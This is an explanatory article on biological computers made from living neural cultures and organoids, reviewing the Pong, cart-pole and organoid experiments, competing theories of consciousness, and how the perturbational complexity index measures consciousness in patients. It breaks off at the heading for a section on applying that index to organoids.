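# Testing Biological Computers for Consciousness and Designing Them to Avoid It

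## What are biological computers, and what would it mean for one to be conscious?

A biological computer is a device in which living neurons do part of the computing. Its builders grow the neurons outside any body and connect them to electronics that send them signals and record their activity. The living part is called a neural culture, whatever its shape. Biologists first kept neurons alive in a dish early in the twentieth century, and *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) dates the first chips that could record from them to the 1970s. For most of the time since, researchers grew the cells to study them. Two companies, Cortical Labs in Melbourne and FinalSpark in Vevey, Switzerland, now sell the use of living neurons as computing hardware.

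The main appeal of biological computers is energy efficiency. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a supercomputer of roughly the same estimated speed needs about 20 million watts. Smirnova, Caffo and colleagues (2023) offer this comparison only as an illustration in *Organoid intelligence (OI)*. But human experience also depends on human neurons, so philosophers and some of the people building these computers ask whether one could come to have experiences, how anyone would find out, and whether engineers could build one that never would.

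### From stem cell to chip

Most of these cultures begin as a donor's skin or blood cells. Since 2006 biologists have known how to turn mature cells back into pluripotent stem cells, which can become almost any tissue. Before that, researchers mostly took neurons from animals, so building a bigger system meant killing more animals, as Kagan, Gyngell and colleagues (2023) point out in *The technology, opportunities, and challenges of Synthetic Biological Intelligence*. Stem cells, by contrast, multiply in the dish. The donor's cell becomes a pluripotent stem cell, then a neural stem cell, which can become only cells of the nervous system, and finally a neuron (FinalSpark, 2025).

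*Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team from Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe grew neurons on chips. The team turned stem cells into two types of neuron, one typical of the cortex (the brain's folded outer sheet) and one of the hippocampus (a structure important for memory). They froze the young neurons and thawed them when a chip was ready. On some chips, they laid down 70,000 astrocytes, which are support cells, before adding 100,000 neurons of each type. A week later, they applied a drug for one day to stop any cells that were still dividing. They kept the chips at body temperature for 60 days, changing half the nutrient fluid three times a week, while the neurons grew connections to one another without anyone designing the wiring.

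The chip is a grid of small electrodes called an electrode array. Each electrode can send a pulse of current into the cells around it or detect the brief voltage change, called a spike, that a nearby neuron produces when it fires. The input is set by which electrodes pulse, how fast and how strongly, and the output is the number of spikes detected at each electrode.

Zhou and colleagues used this to steer a simulated creature around a six-by-six grid to find food by smell alone. In one of the settings that worked, a patch of electrodes in the middle of the array pulsed 4 times a second if the smell was strongest to the left, 22 times if straight ahead, and 40 times if to the right or behind. Software then counted spikes in three outlying patches, one for each possible move (left, right, forward), and chose the move whose patch was busiest relative to its resting level. The electrodes gave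 the culture regular bursts of pulses after a successful move and random pulses after an unsuccessful one. The next smell signal depended on the creature's new position.

This arrangement is a closed loop, because the culture's output changes the input it receives next. The loop's speed matters because connections between neurons strengthen or weaken depending on which cell fired first, on a scale of milliseconds. Hogan, Doherty and colleagues (2026) report in *CL API* that a pulse on Cortical Labs' machine begins 0.08 to 0.12 milliseconds after the command, compared with more than 60 milliseconds on earlier set-ups written purely in languages such as Python.

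The team tried about 1,300 combinations of settings on 26 cultures. In the best-scoring 1% of trials that were spread over five short episodes, the share of steps on which the culture's move matched the smell rose from 0.39 to 0.53, against 0.33 for chance. When the chip held nutrient fluid but no cells, the share stayed at about 0.1 or below, so the cells were doing something that the electronics alone could not. But the team chose that 1% by score, so the gain overstates how much a typical culture improved. In the best 10%, the share rose from 0.35 to 0.42.

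Sixty electrodes among a few hundred thousand neurons pick up only a small, blurred sample of their activity, a limit that will matter for any test of consciousness. Hogan and colleagues note that what an electrode records depends on its distance from the cells and how mature they are.

### Flat cultures, organoids and assembloids

The smell experiment used a thin, flat layer of cells spread over the array. To grow a three-dimensional culture, technicians gently spin young cells together and put them in a dish they can't stick to. The cells clump and sort themselves into a ball called an organoid, a tissue that reproduces some features of an organ, in this case the brain. The organoid can develop without guidance, or technicians can add particular molecules at particular times to make it resemble one brain region, such as the cortex or the brainstem. Annie Kathuria's laboratory at Johns Hopkins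 University was growing 500 to 600 organoids when a reporter visited for Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions*. At about a month old, they were a millimetre across.

Organoids contain a wider mix of cells than most flat cultures do, and some develop layers like those of the cortex. They have no blood vessels, so oxygen has to diffuse in from the surface, and the cells in the middle die if the organoid grows too large.

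An assembloid avoids part of the problem. Researchers grow two or more organoids of different types and fuse them, so that neurons in one connect with neurons in another. In July 2025 Kathuria reported one that joined a brainstem organoid to several other kinds. It was about the size of a small blueberry, and she describes it as a rudimentary model of a fetal brain.

Kagan and colleagues argue that flat cultures and organoids lie on a continuum, since both vary enormously in size, mix of cells and complexity. They work in the industry or alongside it (Kagan is at Cortical Labs), but the argument holds regardless of their affiliations. A large flat culture can hold more neurons than a small organoid, so the label "organoid" is not a reliable threshold for moral concern, although much of the ethical literature treats it as one.

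### What is in use in 2026

Cortical Labs sells the CL1, a self-contained box with its own pumps, life support and software. *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026) describes a CL1 with about 800,000 human cortical neurons over an array of 8 square millimetres, with 64 electrodes, 60 of them usable. The number of neurons can vary, and the mixed cultures of Zhou and colleagues had 200,000. Cortical Labs promises on its product page to keep the cells alive for up to six months. A single unit costs $35,000, or $20,000 each for a rack of 30, according to HotHardware's *Cortical Labs Ships $35K Bio-Computer With Human Brain Cells For AI Research*. Customers can also rent time on the company's machines remotely.

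The promised energy savings have yet to be demonstrated. Zhou and colleagues measured 67 CL1 units over two days and found a median draw of 22.7 watts, slightly more than a human brain uses. Presumably nearly all of that power is used to keep the cells alive and exchange signals with them.

FinalSpark rents out organoids. *Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing* (Jordan, Kutter and colleagues, 2024) describes balls of forebrain-like tissue half a millimetre wide, each sitting on eight electrodes, with four organoids to an array and four arrays on the platform. Nutrient fluid flows beneath a porous membrane under the tissue. The organoids go onto the electrodes at twelve weeks, and the system records from them day and night. The company had used more than 1,000 organoids in three years. In December 2025 it reported that one had lasted seven months on electrodes,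 against a previous record of three months. Organoids stored off the electrodes can live for years. According to FinalSpark's access page, universities pay from $1,000 a month, plus a $1,000 set-up fee, for one user and four shared organoids.

| | Cells | Size | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat culture on a CL1 | about 800,000 neurons | array of 8 mm² | up to 6 months |
| Organoid | about 100,000, or millions in larger ones | about 0.5 to a few mm across | up to 7 months on electrodes, years in storage |
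| Assembloid | the sum of its organoids | up to a small blueberry | varies with its parts |
| Human brain | about 86 billion neurons | 1.3 to 1.4 kg | decades |

The figure of 100,000 cells for an organoid comes from *Brain Organoid Computing* (Talavera and Ulmann, 2025), and the figure of millions comes from Undark's description of Kathuria's. By either figure, an organoid has far fewer cells than a human brain. A CL1 has about one neuron for every hundred thousand in a human brain, and even a mouse has about 70 million neurons.

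### Four words that people run together

Responsiveness is the least demanding of the four. A system is responsive if it changes when its surroundings do. For example, the pupils of a patient in a coma often shrink when a light shines into them. Intelligence, in this field, means success at reaching goals, usually with some learning. The Go program AlphaGo was highly intelligent in this sense, but hardly anyone thinks it enjoyed beating the world champion.

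Consciousness means having subjective experience of any kind, however simple. Someone half asleep who hears a fridge hum without thinking about it is conscious. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as the pain of a toothache. On these definitions, anything sentient is also conscious, but a being that heard the hum and never found anything pleasant or unpleasant would be conscious without being sentient. The difference matters morally because many ethicists think the duty not to harm something depends on its capacity to suffer.

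Researchers writing about biological computers often use one of these words in a different sense from the one their readers assume. When Cortical Labs' researchers reported in 2022 that a flat culture, DishBrain, had learned to play the video game Pong, they put "sentience" in the title, by which they meant responsiveness to sensory impressions. Talavera and Ulmann repeat the claim that cultures have a basic form of sentience, but add that this does not amount to consciousness. Those two statements are consistent if sentience means responding to signals, but contradictory if it means feeling pain. Smirnova and colleagues warn that words such as "cognition" and "consciousness" do not apply directly to simple cultures, and say that they use them to refer to the underlying basic functions. That is reasonable, but a reader who meets the word in a headline will not have seen the warning.

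FinalSpark can release dopamine into the fluid around an organoid with a flash of ultraviolet light. National Geographic's *Scientists want to build 'living' computers* describes dopamine and serotonin as "feel-good" neurotransmitters used in training. Dopamine plays a part in motivation and learning in a whole brain, and it can change how neurons fire and connect in a dish, but nobody has shown that it makes an organoid feel good.

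The field has no settled name. Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues (2026) list a dozen or so overlapping labels in *Synthetic Biological Intelligence*. They reserve "synthetic biological intelligence" for systems with a closed loop and a task, and treat "organoid intelligence" as more concerned with structure and development.

### Theories of what makes a system conscious

Even if people agreed on what "consciousness" means, they would still need a theory to determine which physical systems have it. Researchers have proposed more than twenty, and four kinds come up often in arguments about neural cultures.

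Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, starts from experience. An experience is unified, in that nobody sees the left and right halves of a room as two separate scenes. Tononi infers that its physical basis must also be unified, so that the whole has effects on itself beyond those of its separate parts. Φ (phi) measures this unity. It is roughly how much of the system's cause-and-effect structure would be lost if the system were divided where the division does the least damage. Under the theory, a system with zero Φ is not conscious, and a higher Φ means more consciousness. Talavera and Ulmann loosely summarise the theory as the view that any system that integrates information and learns independently has some consciousness, but learning is not part of the theory's definition of consciousness.

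The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory, and Stanislas Dehaene and others later developed a neural version of it. The theory holds that information becomes conscious when it enters a brain-wide network that broadcasts it to memory, speech and planning together, and that most of what the brain does never enters this network. If an experimenter flashes a word for a few hundredths of a second and then covers it with a pattern, the brain may process the word without the person ever seeing it. On this theory, the person doesn't see the word because it didn't enter the network.

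Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory has weaker requirements for consciousness. When light reaches the eye, activity first spreads forward through the visual areas, and Lamme holds that this stage is unconscious. He holds that experience begins when later areas send signals back to earlier ones and the two keep exchanging signals. These loops can be local, and the person need not be able to report the information they carry.

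Other accounts of consciousness start with the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord. It keeps the rest of the brain awake, and even small injuries there can cause coma, though people can lose large pieces of cortex and remain conscious. Few dispute this, but Jaak Panksepp, Mark Solms and others go further and argue that the most basic feelings, such as hunger and pain, arise in or near the brainstem as part of keeping a body alive. Today's computing cultures have neural loops but no working brainstem attached to a body, so whether someone thinks they could be conscious depends a good deal on which theory they accept.

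### Why the question is still open

Most researchers who write about existing cultures think the cultures are not conscious. The evidence for this consensus comes from reviews and interviews rather than a poll, but the same reasons recur. Talavera and Ulmann report that current organoids lack the complexity associated with higher brain function, and that some researchers think consciousness is impossible without a body. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who works with organoid scientists, told Undark that organoids are too small to be brains and, more importantly, "don't have the right architecture". Size alone is a weak argument, since nobody knows the smallest number of neurons that can support an experience. Architecture is a stronger one because organoids lack some parts that well-known theories treat as essential.

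Researchers are trying to add those missing parts. Organoids grown for more than nine months already show some characteristics of brain cells after birth. Smirnova and colleagues set out a programme to make organoids larger and longer-lived, surround them with more electrodes, and connect them to sensors, to retinal organoids and to one another. Kagan and colleagues, who see great promise in the technology, ask how complex a culture would have to be before it needed moral consideration, and there is no agreed answer. Nobody can ask a culture whether it feels anything, as a doctor can ask a patient waking from an anaesthetic whether she felt the operation. A biological computer outputs a pattern of spikes, and its builders assign those spikes whatever meaning the task requires.

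## Does learning to play a game show that a neural culture feels anything?

DishBrain used a culture's spikes to move the paddle in Pong, a video game in which the player slides a paddle up and down one wall to hit back a bouncing ball. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) reported that flat cultures of mouse or human neurons improved at the game within minutes. An animal that gets better at a game presumably has experiences while it learns, so the improvement might seem to show that the cultures did too.

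### How DishBrain played Pong

The team took neurons from the cortex of mouse embryos or grew human ones from stem cells, and typically put 800,000 to a million cells on each array. The system could record from 1,024 electrodes at once, far more than the 64 on a CL1, but only eight electrodes sent the cells signals about the game. The ball's height relative to the paddle determined which of the eight pulsed, and the pulses sped up from 4 to 40 a second as the ball approached.

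Every hundredth of a second, software counted the spikes in two other areas of the array. If the first area had more spikes, the paddle moved up, and if the second had more, it moved down. Cultures rarely grow evenly, so the software also scaled the activity in each area towards a common level. Otherwise an uneven culture would have driven the paddle into a corner and kept it there.

When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes pulsed together, 100 times a second for a tenth of a second. When the paddle missed, the electrodes pulsed at random places and times for four seconds, at twice the voltage. After a pause, the ball started moving again in a random direction.

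The team based this feedback on the free energy principle, a theory developed by co-author Karl Friston, a neuroscientist. According to the theory, anything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings, such as a cell or an animal, tends to act in ways that make its input less surprising. If that is right, random pulses after each miss should push a culture towards activity that leads to fewer misses.

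The cells responded to electrical signals and never received an image of the game. As Scientific American explained, the researchers converted those signals and the cells' responses into a picture. The researchers could have used the same signals to draw a car swerving around potholes.

### What improved, and by how much

The main comparison covered 399 sessions. The team measured the average rally (hits before a miss) in the first five minutes and again in the next fifteen. It ran the same game with three controls: arrays that held nutrient fluid but no cells, living cultures that moved the paddle but received no signal about the ball, and a simulated paddle driven by random noise. Only the cultures that received the ball's position improved. In a separate test, human kidney cells, which don't fire spikes, did not improve either.

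The gain was modest. Human cultures began with shorter rallies than the arrays without cells and finished with longer ones, but in the last fifteen minutes they still did not have significantly more rallies of over three hits. If the tests compared the early and late parts of each session, the published statistics imply an average gain of roughly 0.6 of a standard deviation for mouse neurons and 0.9 for human ones. The 138 human sessions also came from only 11 cultures, so they are weaker evidence than 138 independent sessions would be.

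A second experiment, of 486 sessions, varied the feedback. One group of cultures received the usual pulses. For a second group, the electrodes went silent after a miss, and the ball then restarted in a random direction. A third group received no feedback, and the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle. All three groups received the ball's position, but only the first group improved over a session. This is good evidence that the closed loop mattered. However, the cultures seemed to start afresh each session over the three days of the experiment, so this wasn't lasting learning.

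### The dispute over "sentience"

Kagan and colleagues defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. A thermostat that detects when a family gets up and gradually adjusts its heating schedule would arguably meet that definition, though few people would think it could be hurt.

Thirty researchers signed *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), a letter objecting to the DishBrain paper. Ilya Monosov and Emmanuel Procyk wrote the letter, and the other signatories commented on it. Balci and colleagues noted that the paper had drawn extensive positive media coverage and a widespread negative reaction among scientists. They argued that the evidence did not support the terms the paper used, that the paper oversold the work and left out relevant earlier research, and that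 such misunderstandings could distort ethical debate.

The DishBrain team replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023). They said they had chosen the word "sentience" to be "deflationary", that is, to claim less than people usually mean by it. They intended it as a technical term, like "surprise" and "belief" in the literature on the free energy principle, where "surprise" measures how improbable an input is and a "belief" is a probability distribution. They conceded that they had not cited some earlier work, denied seeking controversy, and proposed that papers in the field include glossaries.

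That defence is less convincing because the technical meaning is related to the ordinary one. The first work that Kagan and colleagues cite for their usage is a paper by Friston and others called *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness*, so it was reasonable for readers to think the word was about consciousness.

The exchange established that the team had claimed adaptive responding. The reply offers no evidence that the cultures felt anything, and the experiment was not designed to find any. The critics had the better case on the choice of word, since a glossary inside a journal does little to help someone who sees only the headline. Kagan had been more careful in the team's press release, *Human brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong*, speaking of "something that resembles intelligence". A later study of the system, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural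 Cultures*, refers to "simple biological intelligence". These changes in wording add no evidence about whether a culture that adapts has experiences.

### Balancing a pole

In 2026, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz published *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids* in *Cell Reports*. They trained organoids grown from mouse stem cells on the cart-pole problem, in which the controller must keep pushing a simulated cart left or right to balance a pole on it, much as someone balances a broom on an open hand. This is a harder test than Pong because the pole falls if the controller does nothing, whereas a motionless paddle can still hit the ball by luck.

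The team first pulsed each neuron it could detect and recorded which others fired in response. It used this map to choose two neurons to receive the pole's angle and two whose spikes would push the cart. If the pole never stayed up for ten seconds in the first 15-minute cycle, the team chose different neurons.

An attempt ended when the pole tilted more than 16 degrees. If the organoid's average performance over the last five attempts was below its average over the last twenty, it then received training pulses through a separate set of neurons. In adaptive training, a reinforcement learning algorithm chose which pair of neurons to pulse, favouring pairs whose pulses had previously been followed by an improvement. In random training, the software pulsed five neurons in a random order. Some cycles had no training pulses.

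The team called a cycle proficient if the organoid's better attempts lasted more than about 20 seconds. It based that threshold on the top 1% of results from a simulated controller that acted at random. The preprint of December 2024 gives these results for 16 organoids in 38 experiments:

| Training | Cycles | Proficient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 2.3% |
| Random | 68 | 4.4% |
| Adaptive, alternating with other conditions | 92 | 22.8% |
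| Adaptive throughout | 141 | 45.4% |

When the paper came out, UC Santa Cruz (2026) announced a rise from 4.5% with random training to 46% with adaptive training. Judging by the preprint, those figures come from different kinds of experiment. A fairer comparison is 4.4% with random training and 22.8% with adaptive training, which is still a large difference. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing the right neurons, because random training pulsed five neurons at a time and adaptive training pulsed two.

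The organoids' performance also fell back to where it had started after 45 minutes' rest, according to Technology Networks' *Brain Organoids Can Be Trained To Solve a Goal-Directed Task*. The algorithm kept its running estimates of which pulses helped, so some of what looks like the organoids' learning was stored in ordinary software. The article, a republished press release, quotes Keith Hengen, a biologist who was not involved in the work. He pointed out that the tissue had no dopamine, no body to sustain and no goals to pursue, and concluded that the capacity for this sort of adaptation belongs to cortical tissue itself. If he is right, a culture can improve at a task without much of what gives an animal a reason to care about the result.

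### Telling two inputs apart

Yoshiho Ikeuchi's team at the University of Tokyo published the other result in *Communications Biology*. *Scientists Connected 3 Human Mini-Brains in a Dish* (Starr, 2026) reports that the team put one, two or three human organoids on each array and left them for more than two weeks to grow connections. Every day for the next two weeks, the team pulsed two sites on each network, 100 times per site.

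On arrays with one organoid, both stimulation sites were on that organoid. With two, both sites were on one organoid and the team recorded from the other. With three, the sites were on two different organoids and the team recorded from the third. The team then used a machine-learning program to identify from the recordings which site had just received a pulse. They had deliberately picked sites whose effects were hard to tell apart, so at first the program was right about half the time, which is chance level.

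After the two weeks, the single organoids and pairs still gave responses that the program could not tell apart. The responses from the networks of three became faster, more stable and easier to tell apart. The team concluded that repeated input had rewired identical organoids into parts that did different jobs.

The networks of three organoids were also the only ones in which the two inputs started in separate organoids and reached the recorded one by separate routes, which may have made the responses easier to distinguish. This kind of learning doesn't generally require three organoids. In *Repetitive training enhances the pattern recognition capability of cultured neural networks*, a simple statistical method could distinguish the responses of single flat cultures of mouse neurons to two patterns of pulses. *Mini brain organoids ‘reading’ Braille marks key step towards biohybrid computing*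 (2026) reports that three organoids also encoded Braille better than one, but the scientists involved aren't sure why.

"Learned to tell signals apart" also overstates the Tokyo result, because the program told them apart, not the organoids. The organoids did not act on the difference between the signals, and nothing in their surroundings depended on it.

### From learning to experience

Neurons learn by changing the strength of their connections. *Human neural organoid microphysiological systems show the building blocks* reports that organoids can strengthen or weaken their connections after bursts of stimulation, and that some of these changes are long-lasting. In principle, one could explain all of a culture's improvement at Pong this way, without referring to feelings. That doesn't prove there were none, because one could also fully describe the connections in a human player's brain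 without referring to feelings. We need to know whether this kind of learning also happens where there is no experience.

Learning to play a game very probably doesn't show that a neural culture feels anything, since even an insect without a brain can learn. In 1962 the zoologist Adrian Horridge hung up headless cockroaches so that a leg received a shock whenever it dropped below a certain height. Each had a partner that received the same shocks at the same moments, wherever its own leg was. The first group came to hold their legs up, and when Horridge later tested both groups on the same task, the partners did worse. DishBrain's feedback experiment used the same logic sixty years later. Nobody can rule out that a cockroach's nerve cord feels something, but arguing that it might because anything that learns might feel assumes the link between learning and feeling that the experiment was meant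 to test.

People can at least say what they noticed. In 1998 Robert Clark and Larry Squire played tones to volunteers who were watching a silent film, and followed certain tones with a puff of air to the eye. When the puff came while the tone was still sounding, volunteers learned to blink in advance whether or not they had noticed the connection. When there was a short gap between tone and puff, only those who had noticed it learned. Later researchers have questioned whether the two cases differ this sharply. The study suggests that a person can learn an association without being aware of it, but all the volunteers were awake, so it can't show that a wholly unconscious system can learn.

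Robbins and colleagues cite an experiment in which a hydrogel, a water-filled polymer with no neurons, improved at a version of Pong when researchers wired it into the game. They take this as a warning to choose controls carefully. It's also a reason not to infer consciousness from DishBrain's improvement at Pong alone, since hardly anyone thinks the gel had experiences.

How much a result should change someone's mind depends on how much likelier it is if the culture is conscious than if it isn't. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that a culture is conscious, and expects a conscious culture to improve at Pong 90% of the time and an unconscious one 80% of the time. Watching it improve should raise their estimate to about 1.1%. If they expected an unconscious culture to improve only 1% of the time, the same result should raise it to nearly 48%. These figures are illustrative, but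 the cockroaches and the gel are reasons to think the first case is much closer to the truth.

The DishBrain cultures moved away from the random pulses, but this doesn't show that they disliked them. Sand scattered on a vibrating metal plate also bounces off the parts that shake and collects along the lines that stay still. Kagan and colleagues suggest a similar mechanism for the cultures, in which predictable pulses may stabilise connections while random ones disrupt them. A network that keeps changing when disrupted and settles when it isn't will tend to end up in states that bring less disruption. Whether random pulses could be unpleasant matters for how engineers design the feedback.

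Failure to learn is no better as evidence that a culture feels nothing. Someone with severe amnesia may forget a conversation within minutes but still have been fully conscious during it. A culture that never improves at Pong may be receiving signals that represent the ball's position poorly, or may be active in places the electrodes can't reach.

### What behaviour could still show

When a patient with a brain injury squeezes a doctor's hand on request, the doctor can reasonably conclude that the patient is conscious. The squeeze is good evidence because the patient has a human brain, and other people can tell us that they are conscious when they follow requests. We have no such reports from neural cultures, so a culture's behaviour is weaker evidence that it is conscious.

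Some behaviour would still be stronger evidence of consciousness than others. The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka propose a demanding standard called unlimited associative learning. An animal that meets it can learn about new combinations of features, build one association on another, connect events separated in time, and change its response when something good turns bad. They argue that a nervous system capable of all this would probably have what consciousness requires. They treat the capacity as a sign of consciousness but draw no conclusion from its absence.

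Neither DishBrain nor the two 2026 experiments tested for anything like this, and cultures that lose their training within an hour would struggle to build one association on another. If a future culture did pass, the result would be stronger evidence than a longer rally at Pong, because fewer simple mechanisms could produce it. Researchers would first have to show that the culture, not the software training it, had done the learning. They would also have to ask whether a standard based on animals with bodies and whole brains applies to a piece of tissue.

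## Can electrical recordings reveal consciousness in a dish?

Some patients with severe brain injuries can't speak or squeeze a hand, so doctors look for signs of consciousness in the electrical activity of their brains. They usually use electroencephalography (EEG), which measures faint voltages through electrodes on the scalp. Electrode arrays record similar signals from neural cultures. Researchers have compared the spontaneous activity of organoids with that of human brains, and sent pulses into living tissue to measure how complex the response is.

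### Organoids and premature babies

Trujillo, Gao and colleagues (2019) made the best-known comparison in *Complex oscillatory waves emerging from cortical organoids model early human brain network development*. They grew organoids resembling the cortex and recorded from them weekly for ten months. At two months, an organoid's neurons fired together about once every 20 seconds and were nearly silent in between. By six months, each burst contained several smaller peaks, at a rate of two or three per second. Later, the gaps between bursts became irregular.

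A premature baby's EEG has a similar stop-start pattern, with bursts of a few seconds separated by quiet stretches that disappear as the baby nears full term. The team compared its organoids with a public set of recordings from 39 premature babies, aged 24 to 38 weeks counting from the mother's last period.

The EEG data came with 23 features already calculated. The skull and scalp distort some of them, so the team kept 12, most of which describe when bursts occurred and how long they lasted. The number of bursts per hour matched well, both in value and in how it rose with age. The length of the longest gaps also matched well, but the typical length of a burst did not.

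The team then trained a statistical model to estimate a baby's age from these features, and ran it unchanged on the organoids. Its estimates were poor for organoids under 25 weeks old. For older organoids, the average estimate followed true age much more closely, although individual estimates varied a lot. The model could not track the age of flat cultures of human neurons, mouse cultures or cultures of human fetal brain cells.

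This is good evidence that organoids mature on something like a human timetable, but weak evidence that they have experiences. The model estimates age, and a measurement can predict age without indicating consciousness, as a child's height does.

The bursts also have explanations that don't involve consciousness. *Spontaneous activation of cortical somatosensory networks depresses their excitability in preterm human neonates* (Whitehead, Laudiano-Dray et al., 2026) found that a burst leaves the network less excitable for a while, which could by itself produce alternating activity and silence. The EEG of patients under very deep anaesthesia also alternates between bursts and silence. Researchers disagree about whether a baby at 25 weeks is conscious, so even a perfect match would leave the question open. The team could not have repeated the comparison with healthy adults, whose consciousness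 is not in doubt, because healthy adult EEG doesn't normally contain these bursts.

Trujillo and colleagues did not claim that an organoid works like a baby's cortex. Discover's *Brainwaves in Organoids* noted that the adult brain wave most like the organoids' bursts is the delta wave, which is typical of deep sleep. The article speculated that an organoid allowed to keep growing would be "forever asleep" because it lacks the pathways that wake the cortex, but that the right neurotransmitters might wake it. Researchers have since tried something similar on flat cultures.

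### How the perturbational complexity index works

Spontaneous activity can look complicated just because neurons fire independently. A recording of a hundred people talking at a party doesn't show whether any of them are listening to each other. To find out, you could tell one guest some news and see how it spreads. The perturbational complexity index (PCI) applies this idea to the brain.

Adenauer Casali, Marcello Massimini and colleagues introduced PCI in 2013. They drew on the idea from integrated information theory that the parts of a conscious brain affect one another (integration) but don't all do the same thing (differentiation). The method doesn't depend on the patient's senses or movements. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, an international expert review, explains that the pulse acts directly on the brain and the patient needn't perform a task.

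*Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients Using the Perturbational Complexity Index* (Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. A coil held against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse, which passes through the skull and makes neurons beneath it fire. The coil also clicks, so the patient wears earphones that play noise to mask the sound. Sixty electrodes on the scalp record the response. The researchers repeat the pulse about every two seconds.

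Software then estimates which parts of the cortex the signals came from and compares activity before and after the pulse across the repeats. The result is a grid with a row for each place in the cortex and a column for each moment from 8 to 300 milliseconds after the pulse. An entry is 1 if the activity at that place and moment was greater than chance fluctuations would explain, and 0 otherwise. Activity unrelated to the pulse differs from one repeat to the next, so most of it averages out and adds no 1s to the grid.

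The software turns the grid into one long string of 0s and 1s and counts the distinct patterns in it, using a method that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976. Related methods compress files on ordinary computers, which also works by finding repetition. The index is:

PCI = c · log₂(L) / (L · H)

Here c is the number of distinct patterns, L is the number of entries in the grid, and H is the entropy per entry, which measures how evenly the entries are split between 0 and 1. If p is the proportion of 1s, then H = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p). H is 1 when half the entries are 1s, and 0 when all the entries are the same.

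The formula includes H because a string with very few 1s contains few patterns even if the 1s fall at random. In a long random string, the number of patterns is close to L · H / log₂(L). PCI divides the number of patterns in the brain's response by this figure, so it compares the response with a random string that has the same proportion of 1s (*Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*).

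To count the patterns by hand, start at the left and keep adding digits until the piece you are reading is one that hasn't appeared earlier in the string. Cut there and start the next piece. An earlier appearance can overlap the current piece, and the last piece counts even if it is a repeat. Here are three strings of 16 digits:

| String | Pieces | c | H | c · log₂(L) / (L · H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
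| 0000000000000000 | 0, 000000000000000 | 2 | 0 | undefined |
| 0101010101010101 | 0, 1, 01010101010101 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0001101001000101 | 0, 001, 10, 100, 1000, 101 | 6 | 0.95 | 1.57 |

The irregular string has the most patterns, as it should, but the scores in the last column are meaningless because the normalisation holds only for long strings. The irregular string scores well over 1, and simple alternation scores 0.75. *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures* (Colombi, Nieus and colleagues, 2021) used a grid of 6,000 entries for its experiments. An alternating string of that length still has only three patterns, so it scores about 0.006. A random string of that length has around 500 patterns and scores close to 1.

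The constant string has no score because the formula divides by H, which is zero. Sinitsyn and colleagues set PCI to 0 whenever H is 0.08 or less, because they judge that the pulse has had no significant effect.

A brain can get a low score in two ways. If the pulse affects only the area under the coil, most rows of the grid are empty. If a single wave sweeps across the whole cortex, many rows contain 1s, but those rows are nearly identical. A high score requires activity that spreads widely and takes a different course in different places. Researchers often pulse several places on the head and keep the highest score, since a pulse near damaged tissue may produce little response in a brain that is otherwise working.

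### What PCI has shown in patients

The 2013 study tested 32 healthy volunteers and 20 patients with brain injuries. Some of the patients were in a vegetative state, now often called unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, in which people open their eyes but move only by reflex. Others were minimally conscious, meaning they sometimes responded purposefully, for example by following an object with their eyes. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* gives the 2013 ranges as 0.19 to 0.31 for the vegetative patients and 0.32 to 0.49 for the minimally conscious patients. The ranges did not overlap, but they were only 0.01 apart.

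Silvia Casarotto and colleagues ran a larger test in 2016. They began with 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious, including healthy volunteers and patients who could communicate. A cut-off of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious without error. Scores were above the cut-off for dreamers and people given ketamine, who don't respond to their surroundings but often report vivid experiences afterwards. People in dreamless sleep or under other anaesthetics scored at or below it. The team chose the cut-off using the same 150 people, so the perfect result probably overstates the test's accuracy a little.

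The team then applied the cut-off to 81 new patients whose state was uncertain. Of the 38 who were minimally conscious, 36 scored above it (a sensitivity of 94.7%). Nine of the 43 unresponsive patients also scored above it.

Sinitsyn and colleagues repeated the test in Moscow on 24 patients, and the researchers who analysed the recordings did not know the diagnoses. Eleven of 12 minimally conscious patients scored above the cut-off, as did 4 of 11 unresponsive patients. Half of the 24 received pulses at only one place on the head, which may have lowered some scores.

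Together, the two studies detected 47 of 50 minimally conscious patients, or 94%. They also gave high scores to 13 of 54 unresponsive patients, or 24%. Those 13 could be conscious but unable to show it, or their scores could be false alarms. The Moscow team had follow-up results for three of its four high-scoring unresponsive patients. After six months, one had become minimally conscious and two had not improved. But a patient who never recovers may still have been conscious, so follow-up can't settle whether the high scores were false alarms.

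Later work has mostly made the method easier to use. *Utilization of Single-Pulse Transcranial-Evoked Potentials in Neurological and Psychiatric Clinical Practice* describes a variant called PCIst that performs about as well and is much faster to calculate. *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation in Rats* reports that PCI also falls sharply in rats under anaesthesia. Guidelines for diagnosing unresponsive patients now mention PCI, though Sinitsyn and colleagues note that the recommendation is weak.

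This is strong evidence by the standards of consciousness research, but all of it depends on the first group of people, who could wake up and say whether they had experienced anything.

### The proposal to use PCI on organoids

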